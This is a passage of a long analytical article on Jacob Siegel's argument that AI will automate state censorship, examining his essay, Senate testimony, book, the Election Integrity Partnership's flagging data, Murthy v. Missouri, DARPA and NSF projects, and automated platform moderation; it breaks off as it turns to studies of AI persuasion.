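# Jacob Siegel's argument that AI will automate censorship and state control of speech

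## Who Jacob Siegel is and where he made the argument

Jacob Siegel, an American journalist and former US Army intelligence officer, argues that artificial intelligence will automate censorship and state control of what people read and say online. In his account, federal agencies, social media companies, universities and nonprofits built a joint counter-disinformation apparatus after 2016 to combat false or hostile speech, and people ran most of it by hand. He argues that software could do that work far more cheaply and stop a post before anyone reads it, and that outsiders would struggle to notice.

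Siegel made the argument mainly through Tablet, a US magazine of Jewish news and ideas. In 2023 he was senior editor of its news section and of The Scroll, its daily digest. He is now a contributing editor and columnist at Tablet and hosts the Manifesto! podcast with the novelist Phil Klay, according to a biography from the podcast Hidden Forces. Earlier he covered war and security for the Daily Beast, according to his contributor page at Vice. He served in the army in Iraq and Afghanistan before becoming a journalist.

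He traces the argument back to Afghanistan, where in 2012 he was the intelligence officer of an infantry battalion in the west of the country. He described the deployment to the political theorist Eli Karetny in the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How is the State Surveilling and Manipulating us These Days?*, a 2026 podcast interview. The United States had handed most of the region over to Afghan forces. His battalion was the last conventional American combat unit there, so it had far more surveillance and data equipment than a battalion normally gets. One of its tools was Palantir, software that pulls data from separate sources together for analysts. Siegel remembers it as "awesomely powerful" but says it did little to defeat the Taliban or build a working civil society. The battalion's official task was to train and assist the Afghan security forces, as he wrote in "Data-Driven Defeat", an essay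 for the journal American Affairs, but he says he could never work out what the mission was supposed to achieve.

Siegel's war story is an odd starting point for a warning about total control, since the tools failed. Palantir could not help an army pacify western Afghanistan, which gives some reason to doubt that similar tools could steer the opinions of a whole country. Siegel's answer, so far as he gives one, is that officials kept their faith in the tools anyway. In his 2023 essay, he links back to the Afghanistan piece when he describes an American ruling class that believes in "informational and management solutions to existential problems". That explains why people in power would try to control information, but not whether they would succeed.

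### The 2023 essay

The rise of the word "disinformation" prompted Siegel to write. He told Karetny that it was a Cold War relic that hardly anyone could have defined in 2014, and that within about three years it had become the master narrative of American politics. Tablet published his attempt to explain the change on 28 March 2023. The essay has about 13,000 words in thirteen parts, a structure he borrowed from Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird".

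Siegel (2023), in *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century*, claims that the US government launched an information war against foreign propaganda and then turned it on its own citizens. He dates the start to December 2016, when President Obama signed the Countering Foreign Propaganda and Disinformation Act. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which Siegel treats as the lead agency, looked for talent in the technology industry. In the fall of 2017, the FBI opened a Foreign Influence Task Force to monitor social media, and the Department of Homeland Security took on a similar role. He says former intelligence officials also became a dominant bloc in the management of the big platforms, so agencies could use personal contacts to tell the platforms what they wanted.

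Siegel's argument then depends most on the claim that officials and commentators conflated Russian operations aimed at Americans with Americans' own anti-establishment politics. He says this meant that a citizen with the wrong opinion could be treated as part of a foreign attack, and that officials could use methods at home that were meant for enemies abroad. He calls the outcome a crime, the "routine violation of Americans' rights by unelected officials".

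His opening example is Hamilton 68, a private online dashboard that its makers said tracked Russian influence on Twitter. Twitter reverse-engineered the list of accounts behind it. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, concluded in private that real people were being "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse", but the company never said so publicly. Siegel compares this to Senator Joseph McCarthy's secret lists of communists in 1950. The comparison has some force, but the episode is weak evidence of state censorship. A private group smeared people and a company kept quiet, but no official in Siegel's account orders anything removed.

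In the essay, Siegel also picks up "whole of society", an official phrase for enlisting companies, universities and nonprofits in a government aim. The Global Engagement Center used it in 2018, writing that countering propaganda would require "leveraging expertise from across government, tech and marketing sectors, academia, and NGOs". The Democratic National Committee used it too. Governments use such language about many problems, and the phrase alone doesn't show who gives orders to whom. Siegel takes it to describe command, but a reader who thinks the universities and companies had their own reasons for joining in will take it to describe cooperation.

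Siegel introduces AI in the prologue. He writes that the first phase of the information war was clumsy and human, while "the next stage, already underway" relies on AI and on "algorithmic pre-censorship" built into the internet's infrastructure. In part XII, where he gives the details, he makes the weaker claim that AI programs "could" replace the human effort. The prologue's claim is about the present and needs much more evidence than the forecast in part XII.

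### Moderation, flagging and pressure

Much of the dispute over the essay is about what counts as censorship. Content moderation is a platform's decision to remove, label, demote or leave up a user's post. The First Amendment restrains the government but leaves private companies free to set their own rules, so Facebook may delete a lawful post that Congress could not ban. Flagging means reporting a post to the platform as a possible breach of its rules. Anyone can do it, and the platform decides whether to act. Jawboning is government pressure on a private company to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully restrict itself.

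Flagging and jawboning can look the same from outside. Suppose an official emails a platform a link to a post, and the next day the post is gone. Perhaps a moderator read it, agreed that it broke the rules and deleted it. Or perhaps the company thought the post was fine but deleted it because the official's department could make trouble for the business. The email might be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires establishing why the company acted, which usually takes internal documents or testimony.

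Siegel mostly skips this distinction. He writes that Twitter and Facebook "carried out the government's censorship orders" when they restricted the 2020 New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptops. Yet the contacts he describes elsewhere in the essay, citing The Intercept, are monthly meetings in which companies discussed election misinformation with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. Those meetings could have been used to give orders, to share warnings about hackers, or for something in between. His biggest example, the Election Integrity Partnership, which flagged posts to platforms during the 2020 election, raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

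### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the essay appeared, Siegel was one of five witnesses at a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence in Government", chaired by Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. He filed the Tablet essay as his written testimony. The official record of the hearing is S. Hrg. 118-686. On the same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a different Senate panel to license powerful AI systems.

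Siegel told the senators that the risk of government using AI to suppress speech could not be overstated. He warned them against copying "the Chinese model of top down party driven social control" when regulating AI, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *"Oversight of AI" and "Artificial Intelligence in Government" Hearings* (2023). He said that copying it would end the American tradition of self-government.

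But he did not ask for the technology to be stopped. The Kentucky radio reporter Josh James quoted him in *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* as saying there was "no chance" that the government and American companies would give up something so powerful. He also wasn't sure that they should, since that would leave the technology to China. "We seem to be caught in a trap," he added. He fears that building AI will make the United States more like China, but competition with China is also his reason for building it.

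Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said in his opening statement that AI would make government surveillance and censorship easier to carry out and harder to detect. He also thought it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power", and was content for AI to develop as long as fundamental rights were protected. While questioning Siegel, he argued that the government cannot define disinformation at home without violating the First Amendment. Siegel agreed that the law should keep government from using AI to limit protected speech, according to *Dr. Paul Warns of Threat to Freedom of Thought and Expression* (2023), published by Paul's office.

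That remedy addresses only part of the problem Siegel describes. In his essay, private companies do most of the censoring, and officials and nonprofits send them requests. A rule about which software an agency may run would not restrict those requests or the software the companies use to act on them.

Techdirt, a technology site, scornfully rejected Paul's version in *Rand Paul Loses The Plot* (2023). It said he was describing ordinary filtering software, which had existed for years and which the government had never used to take down comments. At most, it said, officials had notified platforms of posts that might break their rules, or had criticized the rules themselves. Techdirt also argued that AI makes no difference to the constitutional question, because the government violates the First Amendment if it removes lawful speech with any tool, and AI can't worsen a violation that isn't happening.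 This is right about the law, but it doesn't address the practical worry that a violation is harder to uncover and easier to keep up when it takes a program instead of a hundred people.

The other witnesses worried more about bad administration than about speech. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023) describes a secret Idaho spreadsheet that cut disabled people's Medicaid budgets, by 35% in one case, for reasons no official could explain. Daniel Ho (2023), a Stanford law professor, feared that agencies lacked the technical staff to use or regulate AI well. The Idaho case is a well-documented example of the kind of power Siegel has in mind, though it did not involve censorship. The state made automated decisions about people who did not know the system existed. When a lawyer asked how it worked, the state called it a trade secret, and getting the formulas took a federal lawsuit.

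### The book

Henry Holt published *The Information State: Politics in the Age of Total Control* on 24 March 2026. By then Siegel had come to see censorship as only the crudest product of the information state, which he described to Karetny as "a form of government itself". He meant a state that rules through control of digital systems instead of through law and consent. He had already written in the essay that the regime's real aim was to rule and that a new form of government was taking shape. The book mostly adds a history to support this idea.

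Siegel tells that history in three parts. "Origins" goes back to the Progressive movement of the early twentieth century and earlier. As he explained to Karetny, President Woodrow Wilson and his allies thought industrial society was too complex for ordinary voters to overrule the experts. They wanted a system for giving the public the right opinions, so that it would approve what experts had already decided. They got the chance to build one during the First World War, when they created the country's first propaganda office.

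The second part, "Conquest", covers the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Siegel regards as the real threshold. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed a program called Total Information Awareness, which would have pooled bank transactions, library records, face scans and other data and searched them for signs of future terrorist attacks. After the press found out, the government closed the office running the program. Siegel contends that the work continued in pieces across other agencies and private internet companies, and that the Obama administration later connected it to the Democratic Party and its allied nonprofits. The third part, "Revolt", covers the disinformation years and ends with the chapter "Limits of Control".

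Siegel argues that an information state differs from an ordinary authoritarian one because it seldom needs to coerce anybody. Almost everything people do now passes through digital systems, so whoever controls the algorithms could interfere at any moment. This claim is much harder to test than the one about censorship, because someone can document a deleted post but not a power that its holders mostly leave unused. A critic could fairly ask what evidence would count against it.

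He also uses the term "the information state" in two ways. Sometimes it means a form of government, but in an article for The Free Press he applied it to the alliance of government and technology companies, a set of particular people and institutions that can change. He told Karetny that President Trump had partly rolled the system back by closing some agencies and restricting federal involvement in moderating speech. But he thought a later administration could easily undo that while the internet still runs on surveillance and the capture of data, which is also why he says that "fighting censorship is not enough". A fair amount of the information state has gone since 2025 if the term means the alliance, but it has barely changed if the term means a form of government.

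The reviewer for Compact noticed a related irony. In March 2026 The Guardian reported on a cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies to run campaigns against foreign propaganda. He suggested working with a military psychological operations unit and with Elon Musk's platform X. Siegel says the earlier effort began in much the same way, though so far the stated target of the new campaigns is foreign.

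In 2023 Siegel described AI as the apparatus's next tool, but he now expects it to replace rule by experts and put power in the hands of a single ruler.

Reviewers disagreed most about Siegel's evidence. Nicholas Clairmont, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Tyranny Through Technology*, found the book's account of recent events "unimpeachably sourced", while Publishers Weekly's *The Information State* called the book "hit-or-miss" and said it "relies too much on insinuation and analogy". When the left-wing magazine The Baffler took down a generally positive review, Siegel called it censorship and pointed to Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher. She replied in The Free Press that there had been no plot. According to Techdirt's *Jacob Siegel’s Error-Filled Book On ‘Censorship’ Got Fact-Checked. He’s Calling It Censorship* (2026), she had asked for corrections to false statements about her.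 Techdirt's writer did not consider the request censorship.

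## The flagging of posts in 2020 and the dispute over its scale

The statements DiResta wanted corrected concern the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which watched social media for false claims about voting during the 2020 US election. Four organizations ran it: the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta was research manager; the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public; Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks; and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Siegel wrote in his essay that the EIP "might well have been the largest mass censorship event in world history".

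His forecast about AI relies on that description. If platforms ignored most of the links the EIP sent them, there was much less censorship for AI to automate. AI might still make mass censorship possible, but that would be new.

### How a report reached a platform

According to *The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, the idea for the partnership came from four students whom Stanford had funded to do volunteer internships at CISA, the Homeland Security agency that helps protect elections. Local election officials had nowhere to send false claims about voting to be assessed. No federal agency had a mandate to correct such claims when they came from Americans, partly because of the First Amendment. The organizers presented their plan to CISA on 9 July 2020, launched the partnership later that month and collected reports from 3 September to 19 November.

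The people flagging posts in 2020 looked for misleading information about how to vote, content that might scare people away from voting, encouragement of fraud, and false or misleading claims that the results were illegitimate. They did not cover attacks on a candidate's character. Claims about legitimacy made up 72% of the cases. These are also the hardest to judge, because "this election was unfair" can be a factual claim, a political opinion or both.

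The EIP logged each case as a "ticket" in Jira, a task-tracking program. A ticket could hold one post or hundreds of links. The EIP's own analysts, many of them students, opened 79% of the tickets. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed on complaints from state and local election officials, filed another 16%. Other groups that filed tickets included the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the NAACP and the Democratic National Committee.

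A junior analyst archived the content, decided whether it was in scope and looked for an existing fact-check. Senior analysts then traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread. An analyst or manager tagged a platform's representative only if the post seemed to break that platform's published rules. The representative could then open the ticket and reply. The platform's staff made the final decision, and the EIP had no power to remove anything.

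In October 2020, for example, a civil society group reported a Facebook post with well-meant voting advice that did not apply everywhere. An analyst found that people were copying it word for word on other sites. A senior analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would know. The EIP kept the ticket open until the platforms had answered.

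### What the figures count

Siegel and DiResta draw on the same project's data but count very different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 859 million | Tweets collected from 15 August to 12 December 2020 because they contained terms such as "vote", "election" or "ballots" |
| 21,897,364 | Tweets about 153 widely shared or high-priority stories, which researchers picked out of the larger collection |
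| 4,832 | Links on tickets, which the EIP checked for action by the platforms |
| 2,890 | Tweets flagged to platforms, according to DiResta |
| About 630 | Links that were gone when the EIP checked on 7 December 2020 |

The 859 million figure measures how much people tweeted about the election. Someone who reminded friends to vote could be in it.

The 21.9 million figure comes from research the Election Integrity Partnership did after its live monitoring had ended. Researchers grouped 181 tickets into 153 "incidents", such as the claim that Dominion voting machines had switched votes to Joe Biden, then searched their collection for tweets about each incident. About 5.9 million were tweets named on tickets, together with their retweets, quotes and replies. Another 1.1 million contained a link from a ticket. The remaining 14.9 million, about two-thirds, came from keyword searches. Some of these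 tweets debunked the rumors. One false claim, that ballots marked in China were being smuggled into the country, spread more on the left than on the right only because people were correcting it.

In his essay, Siegel includes "22 million tweets labeled 'misinformation'" in a list meant to show the scope of a "censorship campaign". He took the list from the Foundation for Freedom Online, run by Mike Benz, a former State Department official. According to DiResta's 2026 reply, *Corrections Are Censorship*, Siegel writes in his book that the EIP classified 21,897,364 tweets on tickets as "unique 'misinformation incidents'". Both descriptions are wrong. Most of the tweets were never on a ticket, and there were only 153 incidents. Siegel's essay links to the page of the EIP's report that gives the breakdown.

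DiResta says the EIP flagged about 4,800 links, of which 2,890 were tweets. She says platforms took no action on about 65%, labeled 25% and removed 10%. The EIP's own report has slightly different numbers: 65% had no visible action, 21% were labeled, 1% were put behind a warning that readers had to click through, and 13% were no longer available. The last group may include posts that users deleted themselves. If tweets came down at about the same rate as the other links, either set of percentages means that a few hundred flagged tweets came down. The research collection has more than 7,500 tweets for every tweet the EIP flagged.

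Mike Masnick of Techdirt makes the same criticism. His site covered the error in April 2023, three years before the book. DiResta says she also explained it to Siegel in person. By then the larger number had spread well beyond his essay. The Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published a letter to CISA's director claiming that the EIP had "successfully coerced" companies into reviewing "millions of tweets".

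The count of a few hundred deleted tweets probably understates the real effect. The links on a ticket were often just examples, so a platform that agreed with a report could act on other copies of the same claim. When Twitter deleted a tweet, its retweets disappeared as well. The EIP also had no way to detect downranking, in which a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Nobody has shown how much larger the real effect was, and the 22 million is still not a count of censored posts.

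Siegel also cites an average response time of under an hour. The EIP found that platforms often replied within minutes of being tagged, especially on Election Day. But it counted a platform's confirmation that it was looking into a ticket as a response. Twitter responded to 185 of the 220 tickets that tagged it, but that figure is weak evidence of how often it removed anything.

### The quarrel over corrections

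At least one sympathetic reviewer, Nicholas Clairmont, got the wrong idea from the book. He originally wrote that the EIP had sent platforms almost 22 million "takedown requests", according to DiResta's *Letter to the Editor* (2026) in The Washington Free Beacon. The Free Beacon corrected his review. DiResta also asked for corrections from the Brownstone Institute, which made none, and from The Baffler, which took down its review less than a day after publishing it.

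Siegel made his charge of censorship in The Free Press. When he emailed DiResta, she did not deny asking for the review's removal, which gave him some reason to be suspicious. He also argued that he had never accused the EIP of flagging or censoring 22 million tweets.

DiResta replied that he had given her 90 minutes to answer his questions. She said the reviewer had told her by email that he himself asked The Baffler to withdraw the piece. The Free Press updated Siegel's article to include her denial that she had sought the piece's removal. If her account is right, the reviewer withdrew his own work, which is hard to call censorship. Siegel's defense of the number also fits the book's literal wording better than it fits his essay, where he plainly used the number to measure censorship.

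DiResta also objected to the book's claim that she led the EIP. Alex Stamos, the director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, led it, and Siegel himself called Stamos the "EIP head" in his 2023 essay.

### The government's part

Siegel's account of the government's involvement is better supported. Stanford and its partners created the EIP "at the request of DHS/CISA", according to the House Judiciary Committee (2024). Fox News traced the finding to an email that a director at the Atlantic Council's lab sent on 31 July 2020. The EIP says that students had the idea and then consulted CISA, which gives the agency a smaller role. The two accounts overlap, though, since those students were CISA interns.

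House investigators found that CISA did not file reports with the EIP itself but had "complete visibility" of what others were reporting and sent the same content directly to platforms. Conservative Daily News quoted these findings from their staff report in *Unearthed Emails Reveal Extent Of DHS Involvement In Censoring 2020 Election Posts*. CISA told the companies in its emails that Homeland Security "neither has nor seeks the ability to remove" content, and that the information might go to law enforcement or intelligence agencies. A company's lawyer could have read the warning about sharing as boilerplate or as a reason to be careful.

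Public's *New Documents Reveal US Department Of Homeland Security Conspiracy* reports that the EIP sometimes used its tickets to recommend that a platform remove a post, make it harder to find or suspend an account for 12 hours. Stanford's lawyers said that no government agency had access to the ticket database. But the EIP's own report describes government partners commenting on a ticket, so officials could see at least some tickets.

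The EIP's data also support Siegel's complaint that a campaign justified by foreign threats ended up policing Americans. Fewer than 1% of the tickets involved foreign interference. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of all tickets, and some of the other claims could not be checked. Jim Jordan, the Republican who led the House investigation, said the EIP had helped censor "true information, jokes, and opinions", according to The Blaze.

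DiResta says that no government agency directed or funded the work. The EIP's report names private foundations as its main backers, though some of the University of Washington researchers also had partial support from federal grants. Investigators established that CISA helped start the project, followed its tickets and repeated some of its reports. The government therefore had a real role in policing speech, but it did not give orders. Platforms following orders would be unlikely to have taken no action on 65% of the links.

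Siegel also argues that government pressure changed the platforms' rules. The removal figures can't settle this, because a company enforcing a new rule also acts on posts that nobody outside it has flagged. He writes that new misinformation rules affected hundreds of millions of posts, though he gives no method for this count. He also writes that the EIP's partners credited "huge regulatory pressure" from government. The EIP did claim to have helped "strengthen platform standards", and it published a comparison of the platforms' election policies that it said led to improvements. But advocacy groups often get companies to change their rules through public criticism. To show coercion, Siegel would need evidence that a company changed a particular rule because it feared the government.

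### What the courts decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued in 2022, arguing that federal officials had coerced platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. A district judge ordered officials to stop, and a federal appeals court largely agreed. It held that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms, which made the government responsible for the companies' decisions.

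In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To get a court order, they had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their posts. For past restrictions, they had to link a specific official's pressure on a platform to that platform's later action against a specific plaintiff.

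The plaintiffs mostly couldn't tie the restrictions on their posts to the government. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Jim Hoft runs The Gateway Pundit, which the EIP ranked among the top websites spreading misinformation in its data, but Twitter had acted against him under its own rule against posting intimate media without consent. He had no evidence linking his restrictions to the FBI or CISA.

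The Court accepted that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices", but it did not decide whether they had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters would have ruled on that question. They described "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General later quoted, but they were writing about COVID-19 posts, not the EIP.

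The majority reasoned that platforms may keep enforcing a policy even if government coercion helped create it, so an order against officials might change nothing. This makes Siegel's point about rules more troubling, because if pressure did shape a platform's rules, the effects could outlast both the pressure and any lawsuit.

The case returned to Louisiana, and the parties settled in March 2026. By then the defendants had little reason to fight. President Trump had declared in an order on his first day back in office that the previous administration had censored Americans, and former plaintiff Jay Bhattacharya was running the National Institutes of Health, an agency he had sued. Senator Eric Schmitt's office, in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), said the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. But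 the parties agreed in the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana that the settlement was not an admission about any fact or law.

Judge Terry Doughty approved the decree, according to Particle News. For ten years, the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to make them remove lawful posts or change their algorithms to reduce a post's reach. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions. The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency breaks the terms, it has at least 15 business days to fix the problem. After that, the court can do little more than order the agency to retract what it said.

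The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false and send the company information that it is "free to use" as it wishes. CISA could therefore forward an election official's complaint about a post today, much as it did in 2020, as long as CISA made no threat.

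## How AI would replace human censors

In "The End of Censorship", part XII of his essay, Siegel predicts that AI will take over the work that the EIP did by hand. Investigators could reconstruct what happened in 2020 because people had filed tickets and sent emails. Siegel expects AI to do away with both, which would leave less evidence to uncover through lawsuits and records requests. He also predicts that whoever runs the new system will adjust people's search results and feeds instead of deleting their posts, so that they never write anything a censor would want to remove.

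Siegel explains how this would work in only a few sentences. AI programs would use "behavioral surveillance dossiers", presumably the records companies keep of what each person reads and clicks, to manage what that person believes. Siegel says in the prologue that this stage was "already underway" in 2023, but he also writes that it "could" happen, so readers have to judge from his examples whether it had begun.

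### The defense contracts

Siegel's military examples are two Defense Department contracts from 2020. One paid $11.9 million to PAR Government Systems, a contractor in upstate New York, and the other paid $10.9 million to SRI International, a research institute in California. He presents them as examples of "weaponized AI technology to dominate the information space".

Both contracts were part of Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a DARPA program for detecting faked media, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. DARPA (2019) told bidders it wanted software to "automatically detect, attribute, and characterize falsified multi-modal media" to defend against large-scale disinformation attacks. Siegel mentions the attacks but leaves out the falsified media, which makes the contracts sound much broader than they were.

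SemaFor relied on a weakness in the programs that generate fakes. These programs could produce a convincing face but give it mismatched earrings, or put a photograph beside a news story that it contradicted. A detector needs to find only one such mistake to identify a fake. SRI led one of the four teams that wrote the detection software, and PAR prepared the test data and measured how well the programs worked, according to DARPA (2021). Human analysts were to receive the results, with the most suspicious items ranked first.

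Siegel could have made a stronger case from DARPA's own announcements. Some of the software was supposed to infer why a person had faked something, which takes more political judgment than spotting a visual detail such as an earring. Accenture, a consulting company, assessed SemaFor for use at the Global Engagement Center. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, the program's manager, Matt Turek, also named federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services as government partners, and both work mainly inside the United States. But DARPA describes no function for removing a post or reducing its reach, and its announcements mention no use against Americans' political speech.

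SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA has since passed its tools to other agencies and to companies, and anyone can download many of them, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). DARPA also hired the company Aptima to turn them into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

Another DARPA program, Civil Sanctuary, is closer to what Siegel predicts. Paul (2023), in *Ranking Member Paul Opening Remarks*, described it as a 2021 project to develop AI that would "scale the moderation capability of social media platforms". Paul said its goal was to multiply the government's power to coordinate censorship, but the words he quoted from the program don't support a claim that strong, and he gave no example of a platform using the AI.

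### The science grants

Siegel's claim about the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the research at American universities, is better supported. He writes that its Convergence Accelerator Track F was incubating "a dozen automated disinformation-detection technologies". Twelve teams received first grants of about $750,000 each in 2021, and six of them later received another $5 million each, for a total of $39 million. But not all of them were building detectors. NSF had invited "tools, techniques or educational materials", and one of the larger projects, Co-Designing for Trust, helped patrons of rural libraries avoid scams on Craigslist. Another, ARTT, suggested replies for people in difficult online conversations.

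Three projects came closer to what Siegel describes.

WiseDex, a University of Michigan project, was meant to help platforms enforce their rules. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* (2021) describes a plan to give juries of ordinary people fact-checks about a post and let them deliberate on whether it was misleading. Platforms would then defer to the verdict. House investigators found notes from the team's pitch to NSF that included the damaging phrase "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The Washington Times (2024) described WiseDex as an AI tool. But NSF declined to fund the second phase, and the project is no longer active.

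Co-Insights, run by the nonprofit Meedan, has the clearest link to Siegel's point about labor. The team planned to use machine learning to "scale up manual misinformation work", according to NSF (2022). The project relied on claim matching, in which software checks whether a new post repeats a claim that people have already examined, even in different words or another language. The team also wanted to deal with "entire categories of harmful information" before individual claims spread. Its first focus was misinformation aimed at Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities, so the project was meant for speech that Americans would see. Meedan says the tools were opt-in and only supplied extra information. The project ended in 2024.

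Course Correct, a federally funded project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, resembles the third of Siegel's changes. Its researchers looked for networks of people sharing claims that might be false. If at least three independent fact-checks or studies contradicted a claim, the team wrote a correction and bought advertisements to show it to people who had seen the claim. Michael Wagner, who led the work, told PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison* (2025) that "we don't want to take any content down". The project tried to change what Americans believed by changing what appeared on their screens, but it did so through public advertising and left the original posts alone. Many people who dislike censorship would call that the right way to answer a falsehood.

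NSF maintains that it "plays no role in content policies". House Democrats also defended the program in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They called the Republican investigation a baseless attack and said researchers had received death threats, but didn't answer its specific findings about tools like WiseDex.

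Most of Track F had finished by the time Trump returned to office. The Federalist's *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) reported that, according to the universities, several projects had closed or were winding down. An NSF spokesman said the program would make no more awards. Course Correct, by then renamed Chime In, was still running when NSF cancelled its $5 million grant on 18 April 2025. The agency said it would no longer support work against misinformation that "could be used to infringe on protected speech rights".

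NSF's cuts went well beyond work that resembled censorship. One cancelled grant paid for research on teaching people about AI, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025). Myers (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* that the wider campaign also ended studies of how to evade censors in China and a project to detect AI-generated videos. Even if Track F was the beginning of automated state censorship, the government readily abandoned it.

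### ChatGPT and the German videos

Siegel's example about ChatGPT is wrong. He writes that NSF's chief information officer, Dorothy Aronson, announced "a set of use cases" for ChatGPT in order to "further automate the production and dissemination of state propaganda". Her remarks, reported in FedScoop's *National Science Foundation looking at use cases for ChatGPT*, were about how the agency's own staff might use the chatbot, and she said nothing about propaganda. The use cases were meant to help the agency write "guardrails". For instance, staff could not use ChatGPT to choose who won a grant, and she worried about them typing confidential information into it.

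Siegel also cites Google's "prebunking" campaign in Germany. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it. According to the Associated Press report that Siegel quotes, Google planned to run short video ads on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to show Germans common tricks, such as taking a photograph out of context. He also quotes Mike Benz, who called prebunking "narrative censorship integrated into social media algorithms". But the German campaign consisted of ordinary video ads that didn't need AI, removed nothing and were not aimed at Americans. Google announced similar ads for five EU countries, including Germany, before the 2024 European elections.

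Such videos appear to have a small effect. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, some of them from Google, tested the idea on YouTube in a 2022 study in *Science Advances* and found that viewers became about 5% better at recognizing a manipulative technique. That improvement might justify the price of an ad, but it is much weaker than stopping people from forming a political opinion.

None of Siegel's examples was a working system of the kind he describes. A few of the NSF projects were early attempts at parts of one, which supports the claim that AI could replace human censors but not the claim that the replacement is already underway.

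### Software in place of moderators

Siegel's prediction about labor looks much stronger when judged by what platforms do than by his own examples. In August 2025, while cutting moderation jobs in London, TikTok said that automated systems found and took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than they could pay people to read, so they had reason to automate moderation regardless of what governments wanted.

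The mistakes are also more numerous than any team of students could make. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that the company had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that he thought one or two of every ten removals may have been errors. Even if "millions" meant only two million, the lower rate implies 200,000 wrongful removals a day. By comparison, the EIP's whole campaign ended with about 630 links removed.

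Kaplan blamed automated systems that scanned for every kind of violation. Meta then limited them mainly to serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and began waiting for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It also began using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as a second check on some posts before removing them. Meta therefore gave AI a new role in moderation while allowing more speech, which shows that a company can use the same technology to remove more or less, depending on the rules it chooses.

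The EIP's work is harder to automate than ordinary moderation. Siegel counts 120 EIP analysts, which works out to only about 40 links each in eleven weeks, because they had to research the claims. Claim matching speeds up this work only after someone has judged a claim, and the analysts often could find no outside fact-check. Today's language models can research new claims. Using them would remove most of the remaining labor, but it would also mean trusting their judgment on the political questions where people disagree most.

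### Whether automation hides the evidence

Siegel points out that the public learned about the earlier system through lawsuits, records requests and "one lucky fluke", Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He thinks battles fought with AI "will be harder to see".

One good reason to agree with Siegel is that automation would make official pressure harder to trace. An official who wants a particular post removed has to tell somebody, and the message may turn up later in court. If the official instead persuades a company to change the instructions for its software, one conversation can affect millions of posts, and no message will mention any particular one. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* already struggled to connect an official's pressure to a restriction on their own posts, and automated moderation would often make that close to impossible. Federal records requests wouldn't help much,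 since they apply to agencies but not private companies.

But software also keeps records more consistently than people do, and a law can force companies to publish them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. Platforms must state in each entry whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. They must report demotions, which the EIP could not detect, as well as removals. The United States has no federal equivalent.

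Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci found many inconsistencies in the 353 million entries that eight social media platforms filed in the European database's first 100 days. X's entries had the most. The database also can't show whether an official influenced the rule the software applied. Automation therefore makes it easier to count a platform's restrictions but harder to find out who wanted them. Siegel's fear that censorship will become harder to see is reasonable for the United States, mostly because American law doesn't require platforms to publish such records.

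### Changing what people see

Siegel's boldest prediction is that AI could shape feeds so well that people would never say anything unwelcome. No experiment has tested this directly, but two studies published in *Science* in 2025 measured how much AI can shift people's attitudes.

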